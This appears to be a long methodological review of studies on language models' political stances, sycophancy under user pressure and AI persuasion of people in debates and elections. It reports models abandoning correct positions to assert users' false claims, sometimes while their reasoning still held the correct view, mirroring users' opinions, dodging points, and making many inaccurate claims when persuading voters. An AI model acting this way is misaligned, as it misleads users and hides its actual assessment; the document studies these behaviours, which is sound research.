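Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, measured stance in the same conversations using both ratings and accepted arguments. They ran 480 debates of 20 rounds between two LLMs about whether human activity or natural processes are the primary cause of climate change. The Discussant had no assigned stance. The Opponent was told to argue for human causes, argue for natural causes or stay neutral, and half the Opponents were also told to manipulate and persuade. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite filled the two roles in all four combinations, with 120 debates per combination.

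Both models rated the statement from 0 to 6 before the debate, after each round and at the end. Half the debates used the opposite statement, and the researchers flipped those ratings so that 6 always meant the strongest support for human causation. They also tracked a second position, which started at the model's first rating. It moved one point toward the other model's position for each argument the model accepted and one point away for each it rejected.

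The two measures matched in only 33.1% of observations for Discussants and 34.7% for Opponents, with average differences of 1.50 and 1.36 points. The one-point rule probably explains much of this mismatch. Models accepted about nine in ten arguments, and if both sides keep accepting, positions three points apart meet within two rounds. But in the mixed pairings, the models' ratings moved further apart, even though the overall acceptance rates imply that they accepted roughly 90% of arguments as Discussants and 87% as Opponents.

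| Discussant and Opponent | Discussant's shift | Opponent's shift | Gap before | Gap after | Change in gap (95% interval) | Debates that narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna and Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | 1.47 | 0.21 | −1.26 (−1.52 to −0.99) | 56% |
| Gemini and Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | 1.85 | 1.60 | −0.25 (−0.69 to +0.19) | 59% |
| Luna and Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | 2.20 | 3.03 | +0.83 (+0.36 to +1.31) | 26% |
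| Gemini and Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | 1.63 | 2.33 | +0.70 (+0.16 to +1.24) | 48% |

The average gap across all the debates was 1.79 both before and after, so pooling the pairings would have hidden the changes within them. The instruction to manipulate had no reliable effect on the gap (p = 0.063).

How far a model's ratings shifted depended more on the model itself than on the model it faced. As the Opponent, Luna moved more than a point toward human causation whichever model it faced. Without an assigned stance, it started at 5.91, almost the top of the scale. Luna Opponents may have drifted from their assigned position back toward that default. If so, persuasion had little to do with how much the gap between two Lunas narrowed. Researchers could test this by giving the Opponent its instructions and asking for repeated ratings while the other side writes about something unrelated.

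We can't infer how models behave on abortion or taxes from one question with a well-established scientific answer. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) covers several datasets and labels each model's opinion on every turn. In its conversations between Gemini models with assigned personas, the share in disagreement fell from 69% at the start to 22% at the end, a much stronger convergence than the two Geminis showed on climate.

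### Default stances in the Swedish election

To find a default stance, researchers need many ordinary requests that don't reveal the user's opinion. Bruinsma and colleagues took 107 proposals, mostly from online voter guides, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a tweet or a policy brief. They wrote every request in three versions (neutral, for the proposal and against it), which gave 24,717 prompts for each of the six models.

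On neutral requests, GPT gave balanced answers at least half the time on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok gave entirely supportive answers at least half the time on 50 proposals. No model's answers mostly opposed any proposal.

This lack of opposition probably comes from how the requests were worded. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. The paper gives "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral request, but it already specifies one side. The audit is therefore better at comparing models on the same proposal. For example, Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03.

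An explicit instruction usually overrode these defaults. Depending on the model, 83% to 93% of texts were supportive when the instruction was to support, and 97% to 99% were opposed when the instruction was to oppose.

The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) says the models are usually in the middle of Swedish politics. The distance measure makes that hard to establish. Party positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics.

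Bruinsma says in the Chalmers release that the team tested the models in isolation, without the conversation history that regular users build up. That history can greatly affect a model's answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned opinion through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5's answers moved toward the views of every kind of user, Gemma 4 refused nearly everyone, and Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else.

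Models that behave very differently can have the same average stance. Timoneda points out that a model that always refuses, one that always gives a balanced answer and one that agrees with everybody can all average 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, particularly since researchers typically score a refusal at the midpoint. A stance measurement therefore needs at least two numbers, one for how often the model takes a position and one for what that position is, and both should be broken down by user.

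### Separating memory from chance

The Center for Information Technology Policy's memory audit used participants' own ChatGPT accounts. A browser extension sent questions such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" through these accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

The audit compared the slant scores of two answers given with memory off, A₁ and A₂, with the score of an answer given with memory on, B. The average absolute difference between A₁ and A₂ shows how much answers vary by chance. The average absolute difference between B and A₁ reflects both chance and any effect of memory. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the audit's figure of 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001). With only one answer per setting, the researchers could not have distinguished personalization from ordinary variation.

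This figure is calculated from absolute changes, so it understates how far memory moves a typical answer. If, for illustration, chance gives each answer a standard deviation of 0.5, two memory-off answers differ by 0.56 on average. To raise that average to 0.68, memory would have to shift every answer by about 0.47, some up and some down. This assumes that memory doesn't also make answers vary more by chance, which the researchers can check by comparing the two memory-on answers with each other.

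The audit's other main result is a shift of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party (p < 0.05). It measures change in one direction, so it doesn't have this problem. Together, the two results suggest that memory changes political answers in many ways, not only by moving them toward the user's party. The group calls both figures preliminary.

The choice of measure mattered here too. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so an audit that checked only those might have missed the slant. An earlier version of the Center for Information Technology Policy's post also reported that answers were 3% shorter with memory on, which is enough to skew a raw count of arguments.

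### How long a position survives pressure

Other researchers test stability by having an LLM play a user who keeps arguing. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the simulated user believes something false, such as that stoplights use weight sensors in the road to detect cars, or takes a stereotype for granted. It challenges the model being tested for up to 25 turns, choosing from 24 tactics. A judge scores each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (asserts the user's claim as true). The conversation ends at the first 0, which the researchers call a collapse.

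| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include 2% to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own results deserve some extra caution.

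Short tests miss many collapses. However, each test stops at the first collapse, so the percentages are cumulative and can't fall. Their rise therefore doesn't show that models become more likely to collapse as a conversation goes on. If every five turns carried the same 42% risk as the first five, Claude would have collapsed on 1 − 0.58⁵, or 93%, of the false facts by turn 25. The actual figure was 74%, probably because Claude held its position more firmly on the questions where it hadn't collapsed early.

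Some models expose their reasoning, the text they generate before replying. In 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analyzed in these models, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In those cases, measuring stance from the reasoning would have given a different result from measuring it from the reply.

Most political questions, unlike questions about false facts and stereotypes, have no right answer. Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 somewhat older models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, many of them contested, over five turns. They counted a model as mirroring on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with a user who supported a claim and with another who opposed it. The median model mirrored on 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued their side without asking. When users argued, the rate ranged from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5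 to 95% for Llama 4 Maverick.

In turn-by-turn judgments, the share of replies on the user's side rose from 22% on the first turn to 71% on the fifth when users asked for an opinion. When users argued, it rose from 41% to 78%. The first reply already responds to the user, so a researcher who took it as the AI's starting stance would miss some of the movement. Researchers have to measure the starting stance in a separate conversation in which the user states no view.

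These tests also need a control for chance. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the final verdict matched in only 79% of cases. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses a neutral follow-up, in which the user says only that they looked at the question again. At an early stage of its training, the small open model OLMo-3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after this message. Without that control, all of those changes would have looked like the model giving in to the user.

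Pressure can also push a model away from the user's view. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), five turns of growing climate skepticism weakened Qwen's position, while Mistral, which had barely reacted to a single message, became more assertive. Llama's statements of climate facts became weaker, but its corrections of myths became stronger. Averaging Llama's two kinds of reply would have shown much less movement than occurred.

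Even the transcript's format affects how stable a model's stance is. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports that about half of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides over three rounds of simulated debate when nothing about their starting position carried over into the debate. At most 1% changed sides when the researchers had assigned the starting position and it did carry over. Researchers comparing stance stability between models therefore have to give every model the same reminder of its starting position, or no reminder at all.

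## Measuring both sides of the same conversation

Most persuasion experiments record only the person's opinion, and most sycophancy tests record only the AI's stance. Jiang and colleagues recorded both in the same conversations. The AI's stance moved toward the user's, and they concluded that this shift was substantial while people's opinions barely changed. But the averages in their paper imply that people moved about half as far as the AI, and that the way the researchers counted change hid this.

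### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues recruited 266 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each participant one of 50 topics at random. The researchers favored topics from everyday life. The question of whether AI should grade student essays scored 5 out of 5 for relevance, while the question of whether NATO should admit Ukraine scored 2. Each topic came with a short scenario, such as a parent-teacher association promoting subsidized GPS smartwatches for students.

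The control group read a single statement by GPT-4o that argued against their view. They then had at least ten minutes to reflect, with web search available, and wrote a note. The standard chatbot group debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes and sent at least five messages. The personalized chatbot group did the same, but the system prompt also contained a short portrait of the participant and their opinion on the topic, reasons and confidence.

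In both chatbot groups, the system prompt started the AI at "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree," whichever was opposite the participant's side. The prompt also said that the AI "may evolve your stance based on compelling points the user raises," so the researchers explicitly allowed some of its movement.

When the conversation ended, the software gave GPT-4o the transcript and asked it to rate its own final stance from 1 to 9, the same scale the participants used. The researchers then converted all ratings to a five-point scale, so that 1 and 2 became 1, 3 and 4 became 2, 5 became 3, 6 and 7 became 4, and 8 and 9 became 5.

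| Group | People | People's average absolute change | AI's average absolute change | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (fixed text) | 83 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalized chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

Jiang and colleagues report that 259 people remained after they removed those who wrote very little or gave incomplete answers, but the three groups add up to 249. The copy of the paper on the University of Washington's website has the same mismatch. The sample sizes in the regressions match 249, so that figure is probably right.

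The claim that people barely changed their opinions is based on the third column. People's average absolute change was 0.12 points higher with the standard chatbot than with the fixed text (p = 0.48), while the AI's was 1.20 points higher.

But people moved further than the AI in a fair number of conversations. In the standard group, the gap between their stated opinions narrowed without the two sides passing each other in 69 of 84 conversations. The AI accounted for more of the narrowing in 44 of these, the person in 22, and they contributed equally in 3. The two sides passed each other in 2 conversations, and the gap stayed the same or grew in 13. People therefore accounted for more of the narrowing than the AI in about a quarter of the 84 conversations, which would be strange if they had barely moved.

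### How far people must have moved

Directed change would measure influence better, but the paper doesn't report it for people. We can still work out limits on it from the gap and the AI's movement, which are both in the table.

Flip the scale where necessary so that the AI always starts above the person. Let P be the person's movement up toward the AI, and A the AI's movement down toward the person. If the gap starts at D₀, then afterwards the AI's position minus the person's is D₀ − P − A. That number is negative if they have passed each other, so the distance between them, D₁, is at least as large:

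D₁ ≥ D₀ − P − A, and therefore P ≥ (D₀ − D₁) − A.

The same inequality holds for averages. In the standard group, the gap narrowed by 3.46 − 1.71 = 1.75 points. The AI started at the end of the scale and could only move toward the person, so its average directed change equals its average absolute change, 1.19 points. People must therefore have moved toward the AI by at least 1.75 − 1.19 = 0.56 points on average.

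People can't have moved toward the AI's position by more than 0.87, their average absolute change. The true figure is probably close to 0.56, because it exceeds that only when the two sides pass each other, which happened in just 2 conversations. So people contributed about a third of the narrowing and the AI about two-thirds.

Errors in the AI's rating don't affect this bound. If GPT-4o rated its final stance one point too close to the person's, A would increase by one point and the final gap would shrink by one point, so the two changes would cancel.

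The control group shows why the absolute figures looked so similar. These people read a fixed text, so any change in the gap came from them. The gap grew by 0.02 points, so their movements toward and away from the text must have nearly canceled out.

| Group | Average movement toward the AI or text | Average movement away | Absolute change | Directed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
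| Standard chatbot (at the lower bound) | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The difference in directed change is about 0.58 points, or 15% of the scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 based on the published means and standard deviations. This estimate is rough, but it's clearly different from "barely shifted."

I am less sure about the control group's figures. This group started an average of only 0.58 points from their own end of the scale, so they had little room to move further from the text. Yet the figures imply that they moved away by an average of 0.39 points, about two-thirds of that room. Perhaps they spent their ten minutes searching the web for arguments on their own side. A mistake in the control group's gap figures would also explain it. If the control group actually moved toward the text, the advantage of conversation over reading would be smaller than 0.58, although the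 minimum of 0.56 for the chatbot group would still hold. The individual ratings would show which way the control group moved.

Regression to the mean is also a concern, because any drift toward milder answers brought people closer to the AI. That drift was negligible if the control group's figures are right, but otherwise it may account for some of the 0.56.

### Personalization

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization increased the opinion shifts on both sides of the conversation. That claim is about the difference between the two chatbot groups, but their regressions compare each chatbot group with the control group.

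The evidence for that difference is weak. The personalized AI moved 0.29 points further than the standard one, and the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.17, which gives p ≈ 0.10. For people, the difference in absolute change is 0.06 points with a standard error of 0.19, so there's no real evidence of an effect.

For the personalized group, the inequality gives a minimum average movement toward the AI of 1.89 − 1.48 = 0.42 points, lower than in the standard group. But in 6 of these conversations the person and the AI passed each other, always because the person moved a long way. In such cases, the bound understates their combined movement by two points for each point that separates them at the end. If all six ended one point apart, the minimum would rise by 12/82, or 0.15 points, to about 0.56, the same as in the standard group.

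Personalization probably had some effect on the AI, since the system prompt gave it the participant's opinion and reasons before the conversation began. This experiment had fewer than 90 people per group, and a larger one might well find an effect.

### When the movement happened

To see when opinions changed, Jiang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, compare each message with the same speaker's next one. It labeled the speaker as moving toward the proposition, moving away from it or not moving. In a sample of conversations, the labels matched human judgment about 90% of the time.

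As conversations went on, the share of turns with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the AI. From turn 21 onward, both sides mostly stopped changing. The researchers think this means people were more flexible at the start and the AI stayed flexible for longer.

That may be right, but the later turns come from a different set of conversations. Only long conversations reach turn 20, and in a session of ten minutes or so, those probably consist of many short messages, each with less room for a change of position. A fairer test would follow only conversations with at least, say, ten turns, from turn 1 to turn 10. The labels also become less informative as real changes become rare, because a classifier that is wrong a tenth of the time will still label some turns as changes even when nobody changes position.

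The AI's stance changed about as often after people's personal stories (40%) as after their logical appeals (41%) or emotional appeals (40%), so the results for the AI don't support the abstract's description of personal stories as especially likely to shift either side. The two versions of the paper also differ on which kind of appeal people used most.

Among the AI's messages, questions about specific organizations or sources were most often followed by a change in the person's stance (83% of the time). But this analysis included only the 73 participants who reported a change of opinion. The AI may have asked the other 93 people the same questions without persuading them, so it's impossible to tell from this analysis which messages persuade.

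Researchers could run this kind of labeling on public logs of chatbot conversations, which contain both sides' words from ordinary use. Logs would be good for tracking the AI's stance across many topics, but much worse for tracking the person's, because they have no control group and no questionnaire. A user who stops arguing about rent control may have been persuaded by the AI, or may have stopped for an unrelated reason.

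### What participants noticed

Afterwards, participants in every group rated how similar their position had been to the AI's at the start and at the end, on a scale from 1 (very different) to 9 (very similar). Jiang and colleagues conclude that people thought the gap had narrowed much less than it actually had.

This depends on how one compares the scales. In the standard group, perceived similarity rose from about 3.5 to 6.9, or 42% of the scale's 8-point range. The measured gap fell by 1.75 of 4 points, or 44%. On this comparison, people noticed nearly all of the narrowing.

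Perceived similarity also rose by 1.0 points in the control group, even though the text stayed the same and participants' own opinions hardly moved toward it on average. People may assume that a discussion brings the sides closer, or they may remember the start as more hostile than it was. Subtracting this rise leaves 2.3 points, or 29% of the scale. That is about two-thirds of the measured narrowing, so participants seem to have noticed most of it.

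However, neither question covered who had moved. Someone could correctly report that the gap had narrowed but believe they had moved toward the AI's view when the AI had moved toward theirs. Whether people can tell the difference is the important thing to know when assessing the worry that they mistake an agreeable chatbot for independent confirmation. A better questionnaire would have people mark the AI's starting and ending positions on the same scale as their own.

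The study's closest measure is a rating, from 1 to 9, of how sycophantic the AI's responses were. The averages were 4.6 for the standard chatbot and 4.4 for the personalized one, both slightly below the midpoint.

### Did the AI yield or return to its default?

Suppose GPT-4o mildly supports GPS trackers by default, but the system prompt tells it to start from strong support in a conversation with a parent who strongly opposes them. After ten minutes, it rates its stance as mild support. The parent's arguments may have changed its stance, or the system prompt's influence may have weakened as the conversation grew longer, so that the model returned to its default.

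Jiang and colleagues' design can't distinguish the user's influence on the AI from the AI's return to its default position, because the AI always started at one end of the scale with the participant on the other side. Wherever the default was, returning to it would either look like movement toward the user or produce no movement. The same ambiguity came up when the two LLMs debated climate change, and one seemed to drift from its assigned role back toward its usual position.

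Measurement error adds to the problem. GPT-4o's rating of its own final stance matched the majority label from two human raters and GPT-4.1 for only 33 of 50 written arguments. If its true stance is still at the end of the scale, any error in the rating will look like movement toward the user.

To tell yielding from a return to default, researchers would first measure the default stance on each topic. They would then vary the AI's assigned start and the user's position separately. If the default is 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, the predictions are:

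| AI's assigned start | What the user argues for | If the AI only yields to the user | If the AI only returns to its default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | Falls | Stays at 8 |
| 2 | Neither side | Stays at 2 | Rises toward 8 |
| 5 | 2 | Falls | Rises toward 8 |
| 10 | 2 | Falls, possibly below 8 | Falls no further than 8 |

The bottom row resembles the conversations in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. There, a fall well below 8 would be evidence of yielding only if the researchers knew the default was 8. The top two rows are the most useful because in each, only one of the two effects could move the AI's stance. When the AI starts at 5, yielding and returning to the default would move its stance in opposite directions, so a stance that stays at 5 could mean that neither happened or that both did and cancelled out.

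Researchers can't assign people real opinions, but they can choose the AI's starting stance at random instead of always having it oppose the participant. For the second row, they could have participants ask factual questions about the topic without taking a side, or have an LLM do so in their place. I would also run every condition with and without the sentence allowing the AI to change its stance, because that sentence might account for much of the 1.19 points.

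Another comparison would help separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. Half the users could give their best arguments, while the other half only repeat that they disagree. If the AI's stated opinion shifts equally far in both cases, the arguments themselves had little effect.

### Spoken conversations about feminism

Frantzi and colleagues did assign the AI's side at random. In their experiment, 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Those outside the control group then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In one condition, the system prompt said that the model supported the view that feminism has not gone far enough. In another, it said that the model supported the view that feminism has gone too far, and in a third, it gave the model no side. When the prompt assigned a side, it also told the model to "maintain your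 stance, if tenable," a firmer instruction than the one in Jiang and colleagues' study.

| Condition | People | Average change in opinion | Estimated effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (recorded their own views) | 164 | −0.22 | – |
| AI argued "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 |
| AI had no assigned side | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| AI argued "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 |

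All three effects are statistically significant. About half of the "too far" AI's +0.38 effect comes from drift in the control group. On average, people who spoke with that AI moved by only 0.18 points, while people who merely recorded their views moved 0.22 points the other way.

The estimates in the last column are for someone who started at 5. For each point higher that a person started, the "not far enough" AI moved them a further 0.25 points down. Compared with a similar person in the control group, someone who started at 8 moved by −0.96 − 3 × 0.25 = −1.71 points, while someone who started at 2 moved by only −0.21. The people who most disagreed with this AI therefore moved the most, and this pattern remained when the researchers left out people who started near the ends of the scale.

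The AI with no assigned side also moved people toward "not far enough," which suggests that GPT-4o leaned that way by default. When assigned to argue "too far," it brought up new evidence in 88% of conversations, compared with 98% when it argued "not far enough." It also hedged more often (89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other conditions) and more often dodged the user's point by changing the subject (55%, compared with 21% to 27%).

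The sharpest contrast was in how often the AI addressed people's original reasons. When it argued "too far," it addressed the reasons of 92% of the users who agreed with it but only 25% of those who disagreed. When it argued "not far enough," the figures were 95% and 83%. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that a model argues better for positions close to its default. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that there may be fewer good and widely accepted arguments for "too far."

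### Sycophancy and persuasion

The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the AI as sycophantic in 98% of conversations with no assigned side and 87% of those with one. The judge's prompt counted a conversation as sycophantic if it showed at least two signs from a list, such as five or more instances of excessive praise, or challenges that the AI dropped when the user resisted. A model could therefore argue against someone for ten minutes and still count as sycophantic because of how politely it argued. The AI's system prompt may have encouraged sycophancy, since it told the AI to "try to keep the conversation going."

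Sycophancy didn't predict opinion change (b = −0.05, p = 0.84), and Frantzi and colleagues treat this as a challenge to the idea that sycophancy is a main tool of persuasion. The evidence for that is thin because only about 40 of the 452 conversations weren't sycophantic, which leaves a 95% interval of roughly −0.54 to +0.44 points. That range includes effects as large as those of two of the three conditions.

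The regression also tests for a shift in the same direction in every conversation. If sycophancy made the AI more persuasive, it would push opinions down in the "not far enough" condition and up in the "too far" condition, and the two shifts would partly cancel. If it made people more confident in what they already thought, it would push their opinions toward whichever end of the scale they started near. The researchers tested whether the effect depended on the starting opinion, which would indicate this second pattern, and found no significant sign that it did (p = 0.15).

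People did find sycophantic conversations more pleasant. On scales from 0 to 10, people in sycophantic conversations rated the AI's arguments 2.7 points closer to their own beliefs, their feelings afterwards 1.9 points more positive and the conversation 1.7 points more persuasive. These are correlations, since nobody assigned sycophancy at random. When two sides already agree, their conversation is likely to be warmer and contain more praise.

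People were also poor judges of the AI's influence. They rated it about equally persuasive in all three conditions, although it moved opinions more than twice as far when it argued "not far enough" as in either other condition. Most (63%) said the AI had supported their view, and 18% said it had opposed it.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The results from Jiang and colleagues and from Frantzi and colleagues mostly agree when both are measured as directed change. At face value they seem to conflict, because Jiang and colleagues found that the AI moved but people didn't, while Frantzi and colleagues found that people did. In Jiang and colleagues' study, people moved about 15% of the scale toward the standard chatbot, relative to the control group. In Frantzi and colleagues' study, someone who started at 8 moved 17% of the scale toward the "not far enough" AI. This is the closer comparison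 because Jiang and colleagues' participants also started far from the AI.

The smaller effects in the feminism study, about 4% of the scale, came from an AI with no assigned side and from one arguing against its apparent default. Jiang and colleagues averaged over 50 topics, and the assigned side would have matched the model's default on only some of them. Their control group also read opposing arguments, while the control group in the feminism study, which used speech instead of text, heard none. Given these differences, the similarity between 15% and 17% is partly luck.

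The studies measured the AI's side in ways that don't allow a comparison. Frantzi and colleagues never placed the AI on the 0 to 10 scale, so we can't calculate an opinion gap. They used sentence embeddings to measure how far each turn was from the opening of the conversation. Users moved more than the AI did by this measure, the reverse of the pattern in Jiang and colleagues' ratings.

But embeddings mostly capture topic, and the AI's prompt kept it on the question of feminism, so its replies stayed closer to the opening. This result doesn't show that people's opinions were less stable than the AI's stance.

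The embeddings showed one change that might involve stance. When the AI argued "too far," its replies began to move closer to the user's language late in the conversation, although few conversations lasted long enough to make this certain. The AI could have been yielding to the user or returning to its apparent default, which was the side opposite "too far." Either would move it toward a user who disagreed with it, but a return to the default would move it away from a user who agreed. Because the researchers assigned sides at random, their transcripts include both kinds of users. An easy first test of the two explanations would be to rate the AI's stance in the early and late turns of each "too far" conversation, separately for users who agreed and users who disagreed.

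## Estimating how far an AI can move people's opinions

To estimate how far an AI can move people's opinions, researchers usually instruct it to persuade users of one side, then compare those users' later opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. Because the researchers choose the side, they know in advance which direction counts as movement toward the AI, and nothing the user writes can change the instruction. They usually don't analyze shifts in the AI's own position.

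The AI may still move toward the user's position during the conversation, and these experiments usually don't record whether it does. They therefore estimate the average effect of instructing an AI to argue for a position, whether or not it maintains that position throughout. This is the estimate a campaign that writes system prompts would want. It applies less directly to ordinary chatbots, which aren't instructed to persuade and often drift toward the user's opinion.

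Some researchers skip the control group and compare two AIs that argue for opposite sides. If one AI moves people up by a points and the other moves people down by b points, the two groups end up a + b points apart. Any change that both groups share, such as second thoughts from simply discussing the question, cancels out. But when a and b are similar, the gap is about twice the effect of either AI, which is easy to miss when comparing it with an effect measured against a control group.

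### What makes an AI more persuasive

The largest experiment of this kind, by Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 LLMs argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues. The three studies included 42,357 people, but the reported total is 76,977 participants because people who joined more than one study were counted each time. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and seven turns.

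The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a control group. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, moved it by 1.2 points, and a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved it by 11.8. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, the average shift was 15.2 points.

The researchers varied several features of the AI at random, so they could estimate what each one added.

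| Change to the AI | Added movement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply by predicted persuasiveness (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
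| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the further training a developer does after a model has learned to predict text. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so that explanation assumes the two versions are otherwise the same.

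The researchers' own post-training is easier to interpret. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from the conversation so far how much the user's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. With this method, a Llama model that could run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

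Personalization had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about it. Some models received the user's opinion and reasons, and others also received details such as age, party and ideology, but no version added more than one point. An argument that persuades one person seems to persuade most others too, so tailoring it adds little.

All of these models are now old. The estimates for scale give some idea of what more computation would add, but the effect of newer post-training is unknown, and post-training made a larger difference than scale did.

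### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, and telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from human campaigning, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than that simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing draws out a person's views before offering arguments. Conversations could last only ten turns, so an AI that began by asking questions had fewer turns left to argue.

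To see why the factual strategy worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more opinion change, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experiment's conditions. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasiveness was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. This is decent evidence that much of the persuasion comes from information, but it isn't conclusive, because an instruction to use facts may also make replies longer or more confident.

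Many of the claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. But claims were less accurate in the conditions that persuaded best. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. It also made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

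In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims probably didn't persuade better than true ones, even though a model that can invent evidence never runs out of it. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, so the inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making so many claims. The researchers also told one Llama model to fabricate information, and its persuasiveness didn't increase. That test is weaker evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so participants read much the same mixture of true and false claims as before.

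The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instructions, personalization and post-training. Opinions would shift by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, and 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate. These figures come from the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, so they are rougher than the other estimates.

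### Three elections and a ballot question

Most of those 707 issues were policies on which people might not have had a firm view. Opinions about presidential candidates are a harder test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned voters in three countries to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

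| Election | Participants | Gap between the two AIs' users afterwards | Average effect per AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Canadian federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Polish presidential, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

The figures for Canada and Poland cover only the participants who used the standard version of the AI. The last column is half the gap, which is a fair summary here because the opposing AIs had effects of similar size. In Canada, one AI moved people 4.6 points toward Mark Carney, and the other moved them 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre.

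American voters had heard a lot about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris by late 2024, which probably explains much of why the effect was smaller. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelics, is consistent with this explanation, since many voters had presumably thought less about that subject. Among the 193 people without a strong view, those who spoke with the "yes" AI ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who spoke with the "no" AI. Even the strong opponents, of whom there were only 99, became 14.8 points more supportive than a control group.

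The conversations also changed how people said they would vote if the election were held that day. In Canada, the share choosing Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher among people who talked to the pro-Carney AI than among those who talked to the pro-Poilievre AI. In the US, the corresponding difference for Harris was 3.1 points.

Here too, the AI was less persuasive when the researchers told it to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. The gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Because the instruction removed arguments as well as facts, the result doesn't show which of them made the AI more persuasive. In Poland, withholding personal information from the AI made no significant difference, which fits the small effect of personalization in Britain.

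In their supplement, Lin and colleagues report that supporters of Karol Nawrocki moved 3.3 points toward his opponent after talking to a pro-Nawrocki AI that avoided facts, and they say the AI caused this. This odd result warrants caution because it compares answers before and after the conversation among people selected for favoring Nawrocki, and regression to the mean would also move their answers toward his opponent.

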